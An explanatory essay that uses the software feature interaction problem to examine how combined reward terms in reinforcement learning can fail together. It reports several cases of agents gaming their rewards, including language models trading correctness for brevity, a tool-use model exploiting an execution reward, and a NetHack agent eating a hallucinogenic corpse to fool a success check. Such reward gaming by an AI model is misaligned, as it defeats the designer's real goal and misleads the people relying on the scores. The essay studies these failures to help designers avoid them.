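# The feature interaction problem in software and its lessons for combining reward terms

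## Features, reward terms and why each is built separately

Engineers build many large software systems by adding features, or increments of functionality, to a base system. They usually design and test each feature separately. Features that pass every test alone can change one another's behaviour when they run together, and there are soon too many possible combinations to check. Software engineers call this the feature interaction problem. Telephone companies ran into it in the 1980s, and researchers have studied it under its present name since about 1990. Makers of cars, household devices and drones encountered it later.

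Designers of reinforcement learning systems often work in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The designer commonly computes this score from several reward terms, each meant to encourage or discourage one thing. Even if every term is sensible, the combination may teach behaviour that nobody wanted, especially in a novel environment, meaning one that differs from the settings in which the designer worked out the reward or trained the agent. People who design or judge combined rewards therefore have good reason to study what telephone and car engineers learned, although it is less clear how much of it applies, because a reward term does a different job from a feature.

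### Features on a telephone line

Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, represents a system organised by features as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on. B is the base, which in telephony is the service that lets one person call another. Each F is a feature, such as voice mail or three-way calling. The plus sign stands for whatever operation the engineers use to compose the features, and the same features can behave differently when composed by a different operation. By Zave's definition, a feature interaction is any way one feature modifies or influences another in defining what the whole system does.

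*Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) shows how two ordinary telephone features can conflict. Call waiting sounds a tone when a second call reaches somebody who is already on the phone, and lets that person put the first caller on hold. Call forwarding on busy sends a call to another number when the line is in use. If a subscriber has both features, a call to their busy line triggers both, but the exchange cannot both sound the tone and forward the call. Neither feature contains a bug, but the system lacks a resolution, which is a decision about what happens when the two conflict.

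The second case involves more people and is harder to spot. Ann subscribes to originating call screening, which stops calls from her line to listed numbers, and Carl's number is on her list. Ben forwards his calls to Carl whenever his line is busy. When Ann calls Ben while he is on the phone, the network connects her to Carl, so her screening fails. If the network had refused to forward the call, Ben's forwarding would have failed instead. Testing either line alone finds nothing wrong. Calder and colleagues point out that the features in such cases may act at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network.

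*Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight common telephone features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the emergency number 911. Engineers had already written specifications for 37 interactions between these features, involving 20 of the 28 possible pairs. This count measures how often features affect each other, not how often they fail. Some of the trouble came from the telephone's limited interface. Call waiting and three-way calling both rely on the "flash", a brief press of the hook. Depending on when it occurs, a flash can get a dial tone, add a party, switch between two callers or drop one. The network software usually dealt with this ambiguity by turning off one of the features, and customers had to learn which.

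Interactions can also involve three or more features. A set of n optional features has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so Griffeth's eight features have 256 and twenty features have more than a million.

### Two features and one brake

Two features of a car can send conflicting commands to the same brake. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes a car with automated emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When emergency braking commands an immediate stop, cruise control may still be commanding the car to match the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the cruise control command replaces the emergency one, the car may crash. This is an override, in which one feature's command cancels another's.

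Features can also conflict without sharing a device. Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce (2008), in *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain*, give the example of one feature that applies the brakes while another opens the throttle. The two commands go to different parts and conflict only through their effects on the car's speed, which may occur a moment apart. Car features usually don't communicate directly, so each detects the other's effect only afterwards, through the sensors. But the manufacturer fixes the set of features before sale and knows every actuator, so analysis at design time is more likely to succeed than in a telephone network, where customers add features themselves. A reward designer is closer to the carmaker in this respect, because the list of terms is short and complete before training starts.

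In the 2010 Toyota Prius, interactions between braking features reduced drivers' ability to brake and led to several crashes and injuries (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014, *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*).

### Interactions that engineers want

Most of the literature treats every feature interaction as a defect, and Zave objects to this. Her example is a family of "busy treatments", features that respond to a busy line in ways such as taking a message, forwarding the call or trying again later. Each treatment has an action, a condition under which it applies, and a priority. The composition operation selects only the applicable treatment with the highest priority. If voice mail and forwarding both apply and forwarding ranks higher, voice mail does nothing, although its own description requires it to act. This is a feature interaction by definition, and the engineers intended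 it. It also saves them work. Without priorities, whoever added forwarding would have to change the condition for voice mail from "E1" to "E1 and not E2", where E1 is voice mail's original condition and E2 is forwarding's, and make a similar change for every other treatment that forwarding outranks.

Other useful interactions add something that neither feature offers alone. For example, a physician calls a patient from home, and an identification feature shows the patient the physician's professional number. When the patient calls back, the physician has gone out, but a "find me" feature attached to the professional number locates the physician. If the patient had seen the home number, the return call would have gone to the home phone and missed the physician.

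In other cases, the software alone cannot determine the right behavior. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. A call for Alice should go to Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk for the day, but not if Bob is on holiday, Alice has borrowed his office and Carol is Bob's secretary. The features and their settings are identical in both situations, so the right answer depends on why people chose those settings.

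In Zave's account, managing feature interactions means detecting potential interactions, distinguishing the good from the bad, preventing the bad ones and enabling the good ones. Interactions between reward terms can also be good or bad. A designer who adds an effort penalty to a speed reward, for example, wants the penalty to change what the agent learns from the speed reward, because otherwise there would be no point in adding it. A method that only detects interactions between terms is therefore of little use to the designer, who also needs to know which ones are good.

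### From telephone exchanges to drones

Features became possible in the 1960s, when telephone companies began to install computer-controlled switches, and the industry has thought of its software in terms of features ever since. By the late 1980s this had turned into a crisis, according to *Feature Interactions* (2014), the record of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Companies wanted to build systems from independently developed features but could not detect or even express the interactions between them. A series of international workshops on the problem began in 1992.

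In a 2003 paper in *Computer Networks*, Calder and colleagues reviewed the first decade of this work and sorted it into three streams: software engineering methods for the design process, formal methods (mathematical descriptions of features that a computer can check for conflicts), and on-line techniques that detect and resolve conflicts during calls. There were about twice as many publications on formal methods as on software engineering, and about four times as many as on on-line techniques.

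Their verdict was mixed. Most case studies were small and tried the methods on interactions that were already known, few operational systems used the on-line techniques, and companies said little about their own practice. The reviewers still thought it too simple to say that the problem remained unresolved and the field had failed so far, because the work had greatly advanced understanding of it. In particular, formal methods had shown that adding features is non-monotonic, meaning that a statement that was true of the system before may be false afterwards, because a new feature nearly always modifies the original service. Reward designers face a version of this whenever they add a term to a reward that seemed to work.

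By then deregulation was opening telephone networks to outside firms, which kept the details of their services private. Two services might run together for the first time on a live network, with no engineer able to examine both. The reviewers also expected problems in networked household appliances and cars. In their car example, a thief bumps the front of a parked vehicle. The safety feature registers a crash and unlocks all the doors so that passengers can escape, which defeats the feature that keeps the car locked.

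The Dagstuhl seminar brought together people who had met the problem in these separate fields, many of them unaware of each other's work. Its organisers judged the telephone research very successful within telephony. Architectures had done best there, because a single coordination rule, such as running features one after another along the call, covers every feature an engineer adds. (Zave, one of the organisers, had co-designed such an architecture.) That success depends on the mostly serial connection between two callers, whereas a car's features run in parallel. The organisers called the problem "far from being solved" across industry. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, still described it as a challenge for the Internet of Things and for autonomous drones.

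### Reward terms and the weighted sum

A reinforcement learning agent acts according to a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. At every step the environment returns a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. The designer writes the reward but doesn't write the policy directly. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the reward encourages and what the designer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward while defeating the reward's purpose.

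The usual combination rule, the operation that turns several terms into one result, is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is a reward term, each w is a fixed weight, and R is the combined reward. In mjlab's *Rewards*, part of the documentation of a robot-training library, every term is a function that returns one number per step, a negative weight makes the term a penalty, and a "reward manager" adds everything up. *CARO* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots that walk over difficult ground, lists fourteen terms:

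| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-velocity tracking | closeness of horizontal velocity to the command | 1.0 |
| Yaw-rate tracking | closeness of turning rate to the command | 0.5 |
| Foot air time | at each landing, the foot's time in the air minus 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Vertical velocity | squared up-and-down speed of the body | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch velocity | squared speed of rocking | −0.05 |
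| Base orientation | squared tilt of the body | −0.2 |
| Base height | squared distance from a height of 0.36 | −1.0 |
| Torque | squared torque at the joints | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | squared acceleration of the joints | −0.00000025 |
| Action rate | squared change from one action to the next | −0.01 |
| Collision | number of monitored contacts above a small force | −1.0 |
| Joint position limit | distance by which joints exceed their limits | −10.0 |
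| Standstill | distance of certain joints from a default pose | −0.05 |
| Foot slip | speed of feet that are touching the ground | −0.05 |

The terms come in different units, so their weights don't rank their importance. Twelve joints at 20 newton-metres each give a summed squared torque of 4,800, which the torque term's tiny weight reduces to a penalty of about 0.05.

A simple calculation shows how the terms interact. The velocity term is exp(−error²/σ), where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. With σ = 0.25 and a command to walk at 1 metre per second, a robot that walks at 0.9 scores about 0.96 on this term, and one that stands still scores about 0.02. If the walking robot also bobs up and down at 0.3 metres per second, it loses 0.18, which leaves 0.78. A single counted collision subtracts another 1.0 and brings the total to −0.22, below the score for standing still.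 On open floor these terms favour walking. In rubble, where the legs keep hitting things, the same terms with the same weights could favour standing still, even though none of them is faulty. This is an illustration, not a finding about a real robot, because the value of σ is assumed and other terms would change the figures.

A term's name also doesn't determine what it does. *SSR* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, also has a term for the time that feet spend in the air. *CARO* rewards swings longer than half a second, whereas *SSR* penalizes swings longer than 0.4 seconds, with a weight of −2.0. Each may be right for its own machine, but copying the term from one list to the other by name would reverse its effect.

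### Why designers split the work

Software teams have practical reasons for working in features. Bocovich and Atlee mention that features let a team develop software in increments and sell variants of one product, and that they give customers, marketers and engineers a common vocabulary. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues add that a feature can usually be traced to a particular requirement. Zave says features are popular because they are easy to add and change, and that feature interactions are the downside of that convenience.

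Reward designers split their work for similar reasons. MotrixLab's *Reward Function Design*, a guide for users of another robot-training framework, recommends "separation of concerns", with one specific goal per reward function and the weights in a configuration file. In Metadriverse's simulated navigation tasks, users can disable a term, such as the collision penalty, by setting its weight to 0. A designer can then train with and without the term and compare the results, which would be awkward if the whole reward were one long formula.

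Telephone subscribers choose their own features, so many combinations may be in use at once, and all of them have to work. *CARO*'s fourteen reward terms allow 91 pairs and 16,384 subsets, but a designer who trains one policy on all fourteen needs only that combination to work. However, the terms' weights vary continuously, so the designer has no finite list of settings to try.

Testing a part alone also reveals less about a reward term than about a phone feature. An engineer can switch on call forwarding by itself, ring the number and see whether the call arrives. A programmer can check that the torque term returns the right number, but a robot trained on that term alone would do best by going limp. Most of the penalties in the table likewise produce no useful behaviour unless another term rewards the robot for moving.

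## What it means for two reward terms to interact

### The definition for features

Zave counts any influence of one feature on another as an interaction. Engineers who want a computer to check for trouble need something narrower, and many of them define interactions through properties. A property is a checkable statement of what a feature should bring about. Calder and colleagues give the basic form. Feature F1 satisfies property φ1, and feature F2 satisfies property φ2:

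F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2

An engineer then combines the two features and asks whether the combination satisfies both properties:

F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", ⊕ is whatever operation combines the features, and ∧ means "and". If the answer is no, the features interact.

Ann's line blocks calls to Carl, so φ1 is "no call from Ann's line reaches Carl". Ben's line forwards calls to Carl when it is busy, so φ2 is "a call to Ben's busy line reaches Carl". Each property holds when only its own feature is on. With both on, a call from Ann to Ben's busy line must violate one of the properties.

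This definition catches only violations of properties that somebody has written down. Calder and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no such list, in which the engineer looks for general signs of trouble. Examples are a deadlock, in which each feature waits forever for the other, and a state in which the system could do either of two things. They think this may be better at finding interactions that nobody predicted. Checking every behaviour is also difficult, because the number of possible states grows so fast. Only a few of the methods in their review could do it, and many examined a selection.

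The definition also includes interactions that engineers want, such as when call forwarding takes priority over voice mail. A broken property is therefore a reason to look more closely, and sometimes the right response is to rewrite the property.

### The same definition for rewards

For rewards, the designer trains one policy on the first term alone, another on the second term alone, and a third on the combined reward. The terms interact if each single-term policy satisfies its term's property but the policy trained on the combined reward violates at least one of those properties. The violation may appear in the training environment or only in a novel one.

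The restated definition includes a training step that the software version lacks. F1 ⊕ F2 joins two finished programs, whereas a designer who combines two reward terms adds two scores, and training then produces a new policy from the total. Whether the terms interact can therefore depend on the learner as well as on the terms, the combination rule and the environment.

The way reward terms interact can depend on the model being trained. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared nine existing ways of combining the three. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight methods improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. When they used the same training procedure on Qwen3-1.7B-Base,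 only the plain weighted sum improved some objectives at the expense of others. The model again failed to learn with one method, and the other seven improved all three objectives.

Penalties also satisfy the first half of the definition more easily than features do. Even a robot that goes limp satisfies the property of a torque penalty, so the designer learns almost nothing about the term when it passes that test.

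### A courier robot in three buildings

The following example is an invented illustration. A courier robot carries parcels through office buildings, and its reward has two terms:

- T is 10 minus the number of minutes taken if the robot delivers the parcel, and 0 if it doesn't. Its property is "the robot delivers the parcel".
- P is −3 for each person the robot passes closely. Its property is "the robot passes nobody closely".

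The robot can take the direct route, take a detour or stay where it is. It trains in the first building and later works in the other two.

| Building | Option | Minutes | People passed | T | P | T + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Direct | 5 | 2 | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Training | Detour | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Training | Stay | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Direct | 5 | 2 | 5 | −6 | −1 |
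| Second | Detour | 12 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Second | Stay | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Direct | 5 | 1 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Third | Detour | 12 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Third | Stay | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the training building the detour scores highest, so the robot delivers the parcel and passes nobody. In the second building staying put scores highest, so the robot breaks T's property, and in the third the direct route scores highest, so it breaks P's property.

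Each term keeps its own property in all three buildings when used alone. With T alone, the direct route always scores 5, more than any other option, so the robot delivers. With P alone, the detour and staying put both score 0 and the direct route scores less, so the robot passes nobody. A designer who tested each term separately in every building, and the combination in the training building, would find nothing wrong.

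The example assumes that the robot has learned to pick the highest-scoring option in any building, perhaps because it trained on many layouts of the first one. A robot that had learned only to take the detour would behave well in all three buildings. Failures in new environments can therefore come from the reward or from what the policy learned. The table covers only failures that come from the reward.

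Changing the weights doesn't help here. In the second and third buildings, the detour earns −2 from T and nothing from P, so with any positive weights it scores below 0, the score for staying put. The designer has to change T itself, which can cause other problems. If T were 20 minus the minutes, the robot in the second building would stop staying put and take the direct route past two people, because that route would score 9 and the detour 8.

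Lu and Jiang derived a rule for the effect of one small training step, which shows how such failures develop. An objective improves if, among the things the policy currently does, those with a higher combined reward also tend to do better on that objective, meaning that the covariance between the two is positive. If the covariance is negative, the objective gets worse while the combined reward rises. If the courier robot starts by choosing its three options equally often, the covariance between delivering (counted as 1 or 0) and the combined reward is +1/9 in the training building and −1/3 in the second. If the robot trained in the second building, its delivery rate would fall from the first step. The covariance depends on the policy's current behavior, so its sign can change during training, and an objective that improves early may decline later.

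### Three ways for a combination to fail

In some cases, such as Ann's call to Ben or a building whose only corridor is full of people, no policy can satisfy both properties. Better training can't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide which property takes priority. A weighted sum always settles that choice, even if the designer never thought about the conflict.

In other cases a policy could satisfy both properties, but a different policy earns a higher total. This happens to the courier robot in the second and third buildings, where the detour would satisfy both. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in language models. They trained a small model with one point for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens (word fragments). Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the model trained on correctness alone gave the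 right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on the sum replied with only "1", in 8 tokens. A third model, which earned the brevity point only when its answer was correct, gave a short, correct response, so the two properties were compatible.

They explain this with a simplified model in which the agent chooses between two strategies. With the values from one of their simulations, a quick guess is always short and is right 10% of the time. Careful work is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. The quick guess earns 1.00 + 0.10 = 1.10 on average and careful work earns 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01, so guessing has the higher total. If the designer really valued correctness nine times as much as brevity, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing would be worth 0.19 and careful work 0.83.

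Li and colleagues proved a general version of this result for GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. In their model, the average course of training ends at the strategy that favours the easier term, whatever the starting point. This holds for any combination rule that treats the two terms alike and gives more reward for one success than for none, as long as careful work sometimes fails and the two strategies don't always satisfy both terms. The proof covers a very simple choice, but correctness also fell severely in most of the experimental settings. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a similar failure in a search agent trained with five reward terms. Its training reward stood at about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

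A combination can also fail when the agent learns a skill from one term and uses it to exploit a flaw in another. Suppose the courier robot's software counts a parcel as delivered as soon as the tray is empty. A robot trained on T alone never learns to tip its tray, so the flaw does no harm. The designer then adds a term that rewards tilting the tray to keep parcels level on ramps. Once the robot can tilt the tray, it can tip the parcel off at the start and collect the full 10 points. An agent for the computer game NetHack failed in a similar way.

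This last type of failure depends on the limits of training. A perfect optimiser would have found the trick with T alone, so T would have failed its own test. When a term passes a test alone, the result holds only for an agent with the skills it had during that test. This type of failure also needs a different repair. The designer of the tray robot should fix how the software detects delivery, because lowering the weight on tilting would leave a flaw that the agent could exploit once it learned another suitable skill.

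### Whether machine learning inherits the problem

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) argues that machine learning faces a more severe form of the feature interaction problem. The paper covers systems made of several trained models, not reward terms, so only part of its argument applies directly.

Their main example is a system that writes captions for photographs. One model lists the objects in the picture, a second writes 500 plausible sentences about those objects, and a third picks the best sentence. For a photograph of a cake, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". No single model was clearly to blame. The first had reported a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The second had described the blender, oddly, as "sitting", and the third had picked the sentence despite the low confidence.

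Improving one model can also make the whole system worse. The system captioned another picture as a teddy bear on top of a computer, although it contained no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the new caption included a person the first model had not listed.

Kästner and colleagues trace both problems to missing specifications. They compare the caption system with tax software, in which one component computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the report. A specification determines whether each component's output is right for its input, so an engineer can find the faulty component, and fixing it can't make a correct result wrong. Nobody can write such a specification for a good caption, so engineers measure how often each model does well, and these rates don't combine in any simple way.

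They argue that this difficulty isn't new, because ordinary software often has weak specifications too. A house may have separate controllers for the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows. An engineer can describe each one, but the fan may blow the warm air out of an open window. To predict the temperature, the engineer would need to know the house's layout and how air moves through it. Michael Jackson, a researcher in requirements engineering, said in a discussion at Dagstuhl that "the physical world has no compositionality". A system is compositional if its behaviour follows from the behaviour of its parts and the rule for combining them.

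Engineers divide systems into parts anyway, because nobody can think about all of a large system at once. According to Kästner and colleagues, this works most of the time, and engineers have learned to prepare for the cases where it doesn't. They conclude that people who build systems from trained models should do the same.

Jackson's remark applies to the courier robot. The reward is compositional, since a route's score is exactly T + P, but the robot's behaviour is not. Somebody who knows that T alone leads to the direct route and that P alone leads to avoiding people still can't predict which route the robot will take under T + P without a map of the building and the positions of the people. The terms affect each other through the corridors, as the heater and the fan do through the air.

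A later experiment offers some support for the claim that machine learning systems have this problem, though less than it first appears to. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language-model agents: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. In every setting, some smaller combination did at least as well as all five. With one 8-billion-parameter model, tools alone scored 0.233 on a question-answering test, while the full set scored 0.177. On mathematics problems, agents solved 43% with the best three components and 24% with all five.

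However, a formula that added up a separate effect for each component explained about 92% of the variation on the question-answering test, and it predicted new cases better than a formula with pairwise interactions. Much of the loss came from components that were harmful on average, especially planning. The gap also shrank to less than 1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model in the experiment. These components are parts of a running agent, so the result bears only indirectly on reward terms. It does show that a combination can perform poorly without much interaction, and that a designer should check whether any single term is harmful before looking for harmful pairs.

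### How reward terms differ from features

A call either reaches Carl or doesn't, but a reward term is a quantity, and the designer usually expects to trade some of it for something else. In the training building, adding P lowers the robot's T score from 5 to 2, which is what the designer wanted. If the designer had written T's property as "the robot takes the fastest route", the same result would count as a failure. Properties for reward terms therefore need thresholds, which the designer has to choose.

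Arguably, the robot does nothing wrong in the third building. The reward treats one close pass as equal to three minutes, and the direct route saves seven minutes with one close pass. If the designer intended that exchange rate, the robot is right and the property "passes nobody closely" is too strict, but if the designer intended the property, the exchange rate is wrong.

It is possible to test an exchange rate against what people want. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a method that uses a bad outcome A, a middling outcome B and a good outcome C. For some probability p, a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise is worth exactly as much as B:

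G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

G is the total reward for each outcome. For a self-driving car, A can be a crash, B leaving the car parked and C a successful trip. The designer can convert p to the number of kilometres per collision at which driving is worth as much as not driving, and compare that number with the risk that people accept. For the courier robot, A can be the direct route past two people (−1), B staying put (0) and C the eight-minute detour (2). Then p is 1/3, so a robot that passes two people closely on two trips out of three and takes the detour on the third earns the same average reward as one that never leaves. The people who work in the building can say whether they agree with that trade-off. A combined reward can therefore fail a test of its exchange rates, even though a single term has no pass or fail.

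A smooth change in a weight can also produce an abrupt failure. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes simulated people who learned to press buttons. The reward combined the distance to the button, a bonus for success and a penalty for effort. For three of the effort models, weights above 10 on the penalty stopped the agent from completing the task or left it pressing only the button nearest to its starting position. This experiment measured a failure like that of the courier robot that stays put. It suggests that properties remain useful even though reward terms are quantities.

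Another difference from call forwarding is that training searches for high scores. A telephone engineer can ignore an interaction that needs a very unlikely series of events, but a reward designer can't do so as easily, because training may make that series common if it earns a high score. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a reward for generating new materials that grew term by term. The researchers added each term or guard after a policy found a way to score well without producing better materials. One policy generated structures made of a single chemical element until the researchers gave all such structures a fixed penalty.

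The flaw can also be in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule is wrong from those where the environment contains a glitch or lacks a constraint, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. A designer who looks only at pairs of terms could miss a simulator glitch that an agent can exploit to increase just one of them.

People search for loopholes in software, as an optimiser does in a reward. For example, a thief might bump a parked car to open it. But a reward designer faces such a search in every training run.

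The third difference appears after training. An engineer can switch off call forwarding in a running exchange and see whether the problem goes away. A trained policy usually has no part that corresponds to P. Deleting P from the reward formula doesn't change the trained policy, so the designer has to train again without P to see its effect. Even retraining may not isolate that effect, since Lu and Jiang's results show that a different model can respond differently to the same terms. The cause of a failure is therefore even harder to find than in the caption system, where researchers could at least inspect what each model passed to the next. For the same reason, a coordinator normally has no separate commands from T and P to resolve while the robot is moving.

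### Unhackable rewards and leaving terms out

Since terms can interfere with each other, a designer might prefer to use fewer of them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when it is safe to train on a simplified reward. They compare a true reward, which captures everything the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent trains on. J(π) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

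J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and changing the policy to raise the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. Their rough guide is that leaving things out is safe if together they matter less than any one of those that remain.

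Even this modest guide fails if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that omits only the kitchen ranks a policy that cleans just the attic above a better one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The first policy earns 1 from both the proxy and the true reward, while the second earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward.

Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the total for one and lowers it for the other. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, this is possible only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order or at least one gives every policy the same total. A policy's total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so any reward that distinguishes between policies defines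 a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards define different directions, some small change to the policy raises one total and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies close to the best proxy score are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room for such changes.

The theorem holds for any two rewards, so it also applies to two terms of the same reward. If neither term is trivial and they rank policies differently, some change of policy improves one term and worsens the other. Nearly all pairs of terms therefore conflict somewhere, and a designer can't learn much by asking whether two terms ever do. It is more useful to ask whether the conflict breaks a property that matters, and whether training is likely to reach that conflict.

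The theorem implies that a reward that leaves terms out is almost never guaranteed to be safe. If an omitted term affects how the designer ranks policies, the remaining reward will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Longer rewards aren't guaranteed to be safe either, because a reward with fifty terms is also hackable unless it ranks every policy as the true reward does. However, Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from this result, which is that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.

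The same 2026 paper extends the analysis to changes in the environment. A fixed reward can rank two policies in opposite orders in different environments. For example, the courier robot's reward for taking the detour is 2 in the training building and −2 in the other two, while staying put earns 0 in all three. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, and finds that even a finite set gives no general guarantee against them. A reversal isn't always a fault, since the designer might also want the robot to stay put if the detour took three hours.

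Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. One reason is that the definition counts policies that training would almost never find. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle do great good by solving climate change. Its reward gives no credit for this, but nobody needs to worry about the omission. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before deploying it.

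*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition for practical use. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one already in use. Hacking occurs if the policy that scores highest on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. A designer can get closer to checking this definition because it compares two policies instead of making a claim about all of them.

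Experiments suggest that removing a reward term can do as much harm as adding one. *TIER* (2026) trained a language model to use software tools in several steps and removed the reward's components one at a time. Without the component that checked how the model filled in its requests, the model sent most questions to a few tools that reliably ran, collecting the reward for successful execution while giving wrong answers. The removed component had kept the model from exploiting the execution reward in this way.

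*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar benefit from adding a term. Image generators trained only to include the requested objects produced bare pictures with missing backgrounds. A second reward, based on human preferences, reduced and delayed this problem, but it could still return with enough training.

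## Recorded cases of reward terms that failed together

Accounts of surprising failures rarely compare training on each reward term alone with training on the combination. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. None of its five categories covers combined rewards, although one of the cases is a NetHack agent that failed because of them. The evidence is uneven. The NetHack researchers trained on each reward alone, the developer of a search agent did so for one of five terms, and OpenAI published no such comparison for its GPT-4o update.

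### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

NetHack is a computer game in which a player descends through a dungeon, fighting monsters and collecting items. The program generates a new dungeon for every game. In one standard research task, an agent has to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. It receives a reward of 50 for doing so and nothing before then, so an agent that keeps dying on the upper levels gets no reward to learn from.

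Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward, which they derived from a language model's judgements about the game. NetHack prints a short message, such as "The door opens.", on about 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers gave pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model, and asked it to pick the better one. They then trained a small network to give each message a score r that fits these choices, using the formula

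P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

During play, the agent earns r / Nᵝ for a message, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game and β sets how quickly a repeated message loses value. Messages with low scores earn nothing. The combined reward is a weighted sum of this message reward and the task reward.

The agent trained on the message reward alone killed more monsters, lived longer and scored higher than an agent trained on the game's own score, but it never found the oracle. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found it either, and learned nothing useful. The agent trained on the sum of the two rewards completed the task in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

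Then the researchers looked at how it played. The agent almost never went past the first level. Instead, it did the following:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. During a hallucination, the game draws monsters as other characters, such as a yeti.
3. It looked for another monster and stayed close without attacking, even though the monster might attack.
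4. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the game eventually drew the monster as the oracle. The task's software checks only whether the oracle's symbol is near the agent, so it recorded a success.

Like the courier robot that tips its tray, this agent used a skill it learned from one reward term to exploit a flaw in another. The task reward had the flaw from the start, but an agent trained only on that reward couldn't survive long enough to find it. The message reward taught the agent to survive and fight. Klissarov and colleagues call this kind of failure "misalignment by composition".

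The success rate did not reveal the problem because it came from the same faulty check as the reward. A record of how deep the agent went would have shown the trick immediately.

Whether the case meets the definition of an interaction depends on how the designer writes the property of the task reward. The agent trained on the task reward alone already violates the property "the agent reaches the oracle". It satisfies "whenever the game records a success, the agent has reached the oracle", but only because the game never records a success for that agent. A better control would be an agent that first learned to survive in some other way, perhaps from recordings of human play, and was then trained on the task reward alone. If it also went looking for yellow molds, the faulty check would explain the failure, and the message reward would matter only as one possible source of skill.

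Another experiment gives better evidence of an interaction. The researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2, keeping nearly the same meaning, and trained new agents. When the task was to maximise the game score, the new wording did not significantly change performance. On the oracle task, the agent trained with the new wording stopped using the hallucination trick and learned to go down the dungeon and look for the oracle. Both versions had the same flawed task reward, so the flaw alone can't explain why only one agent exploited it.

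This result suggests that interactions are hard to predict from a list of terms. Two message rewards with nearly the same description led to opposite behaviour, though a comparison on the score task would have suggested that they were interchangeable. The reworded version may still be unsafe, because the faulty check was still there and the model might have found it with longer training.

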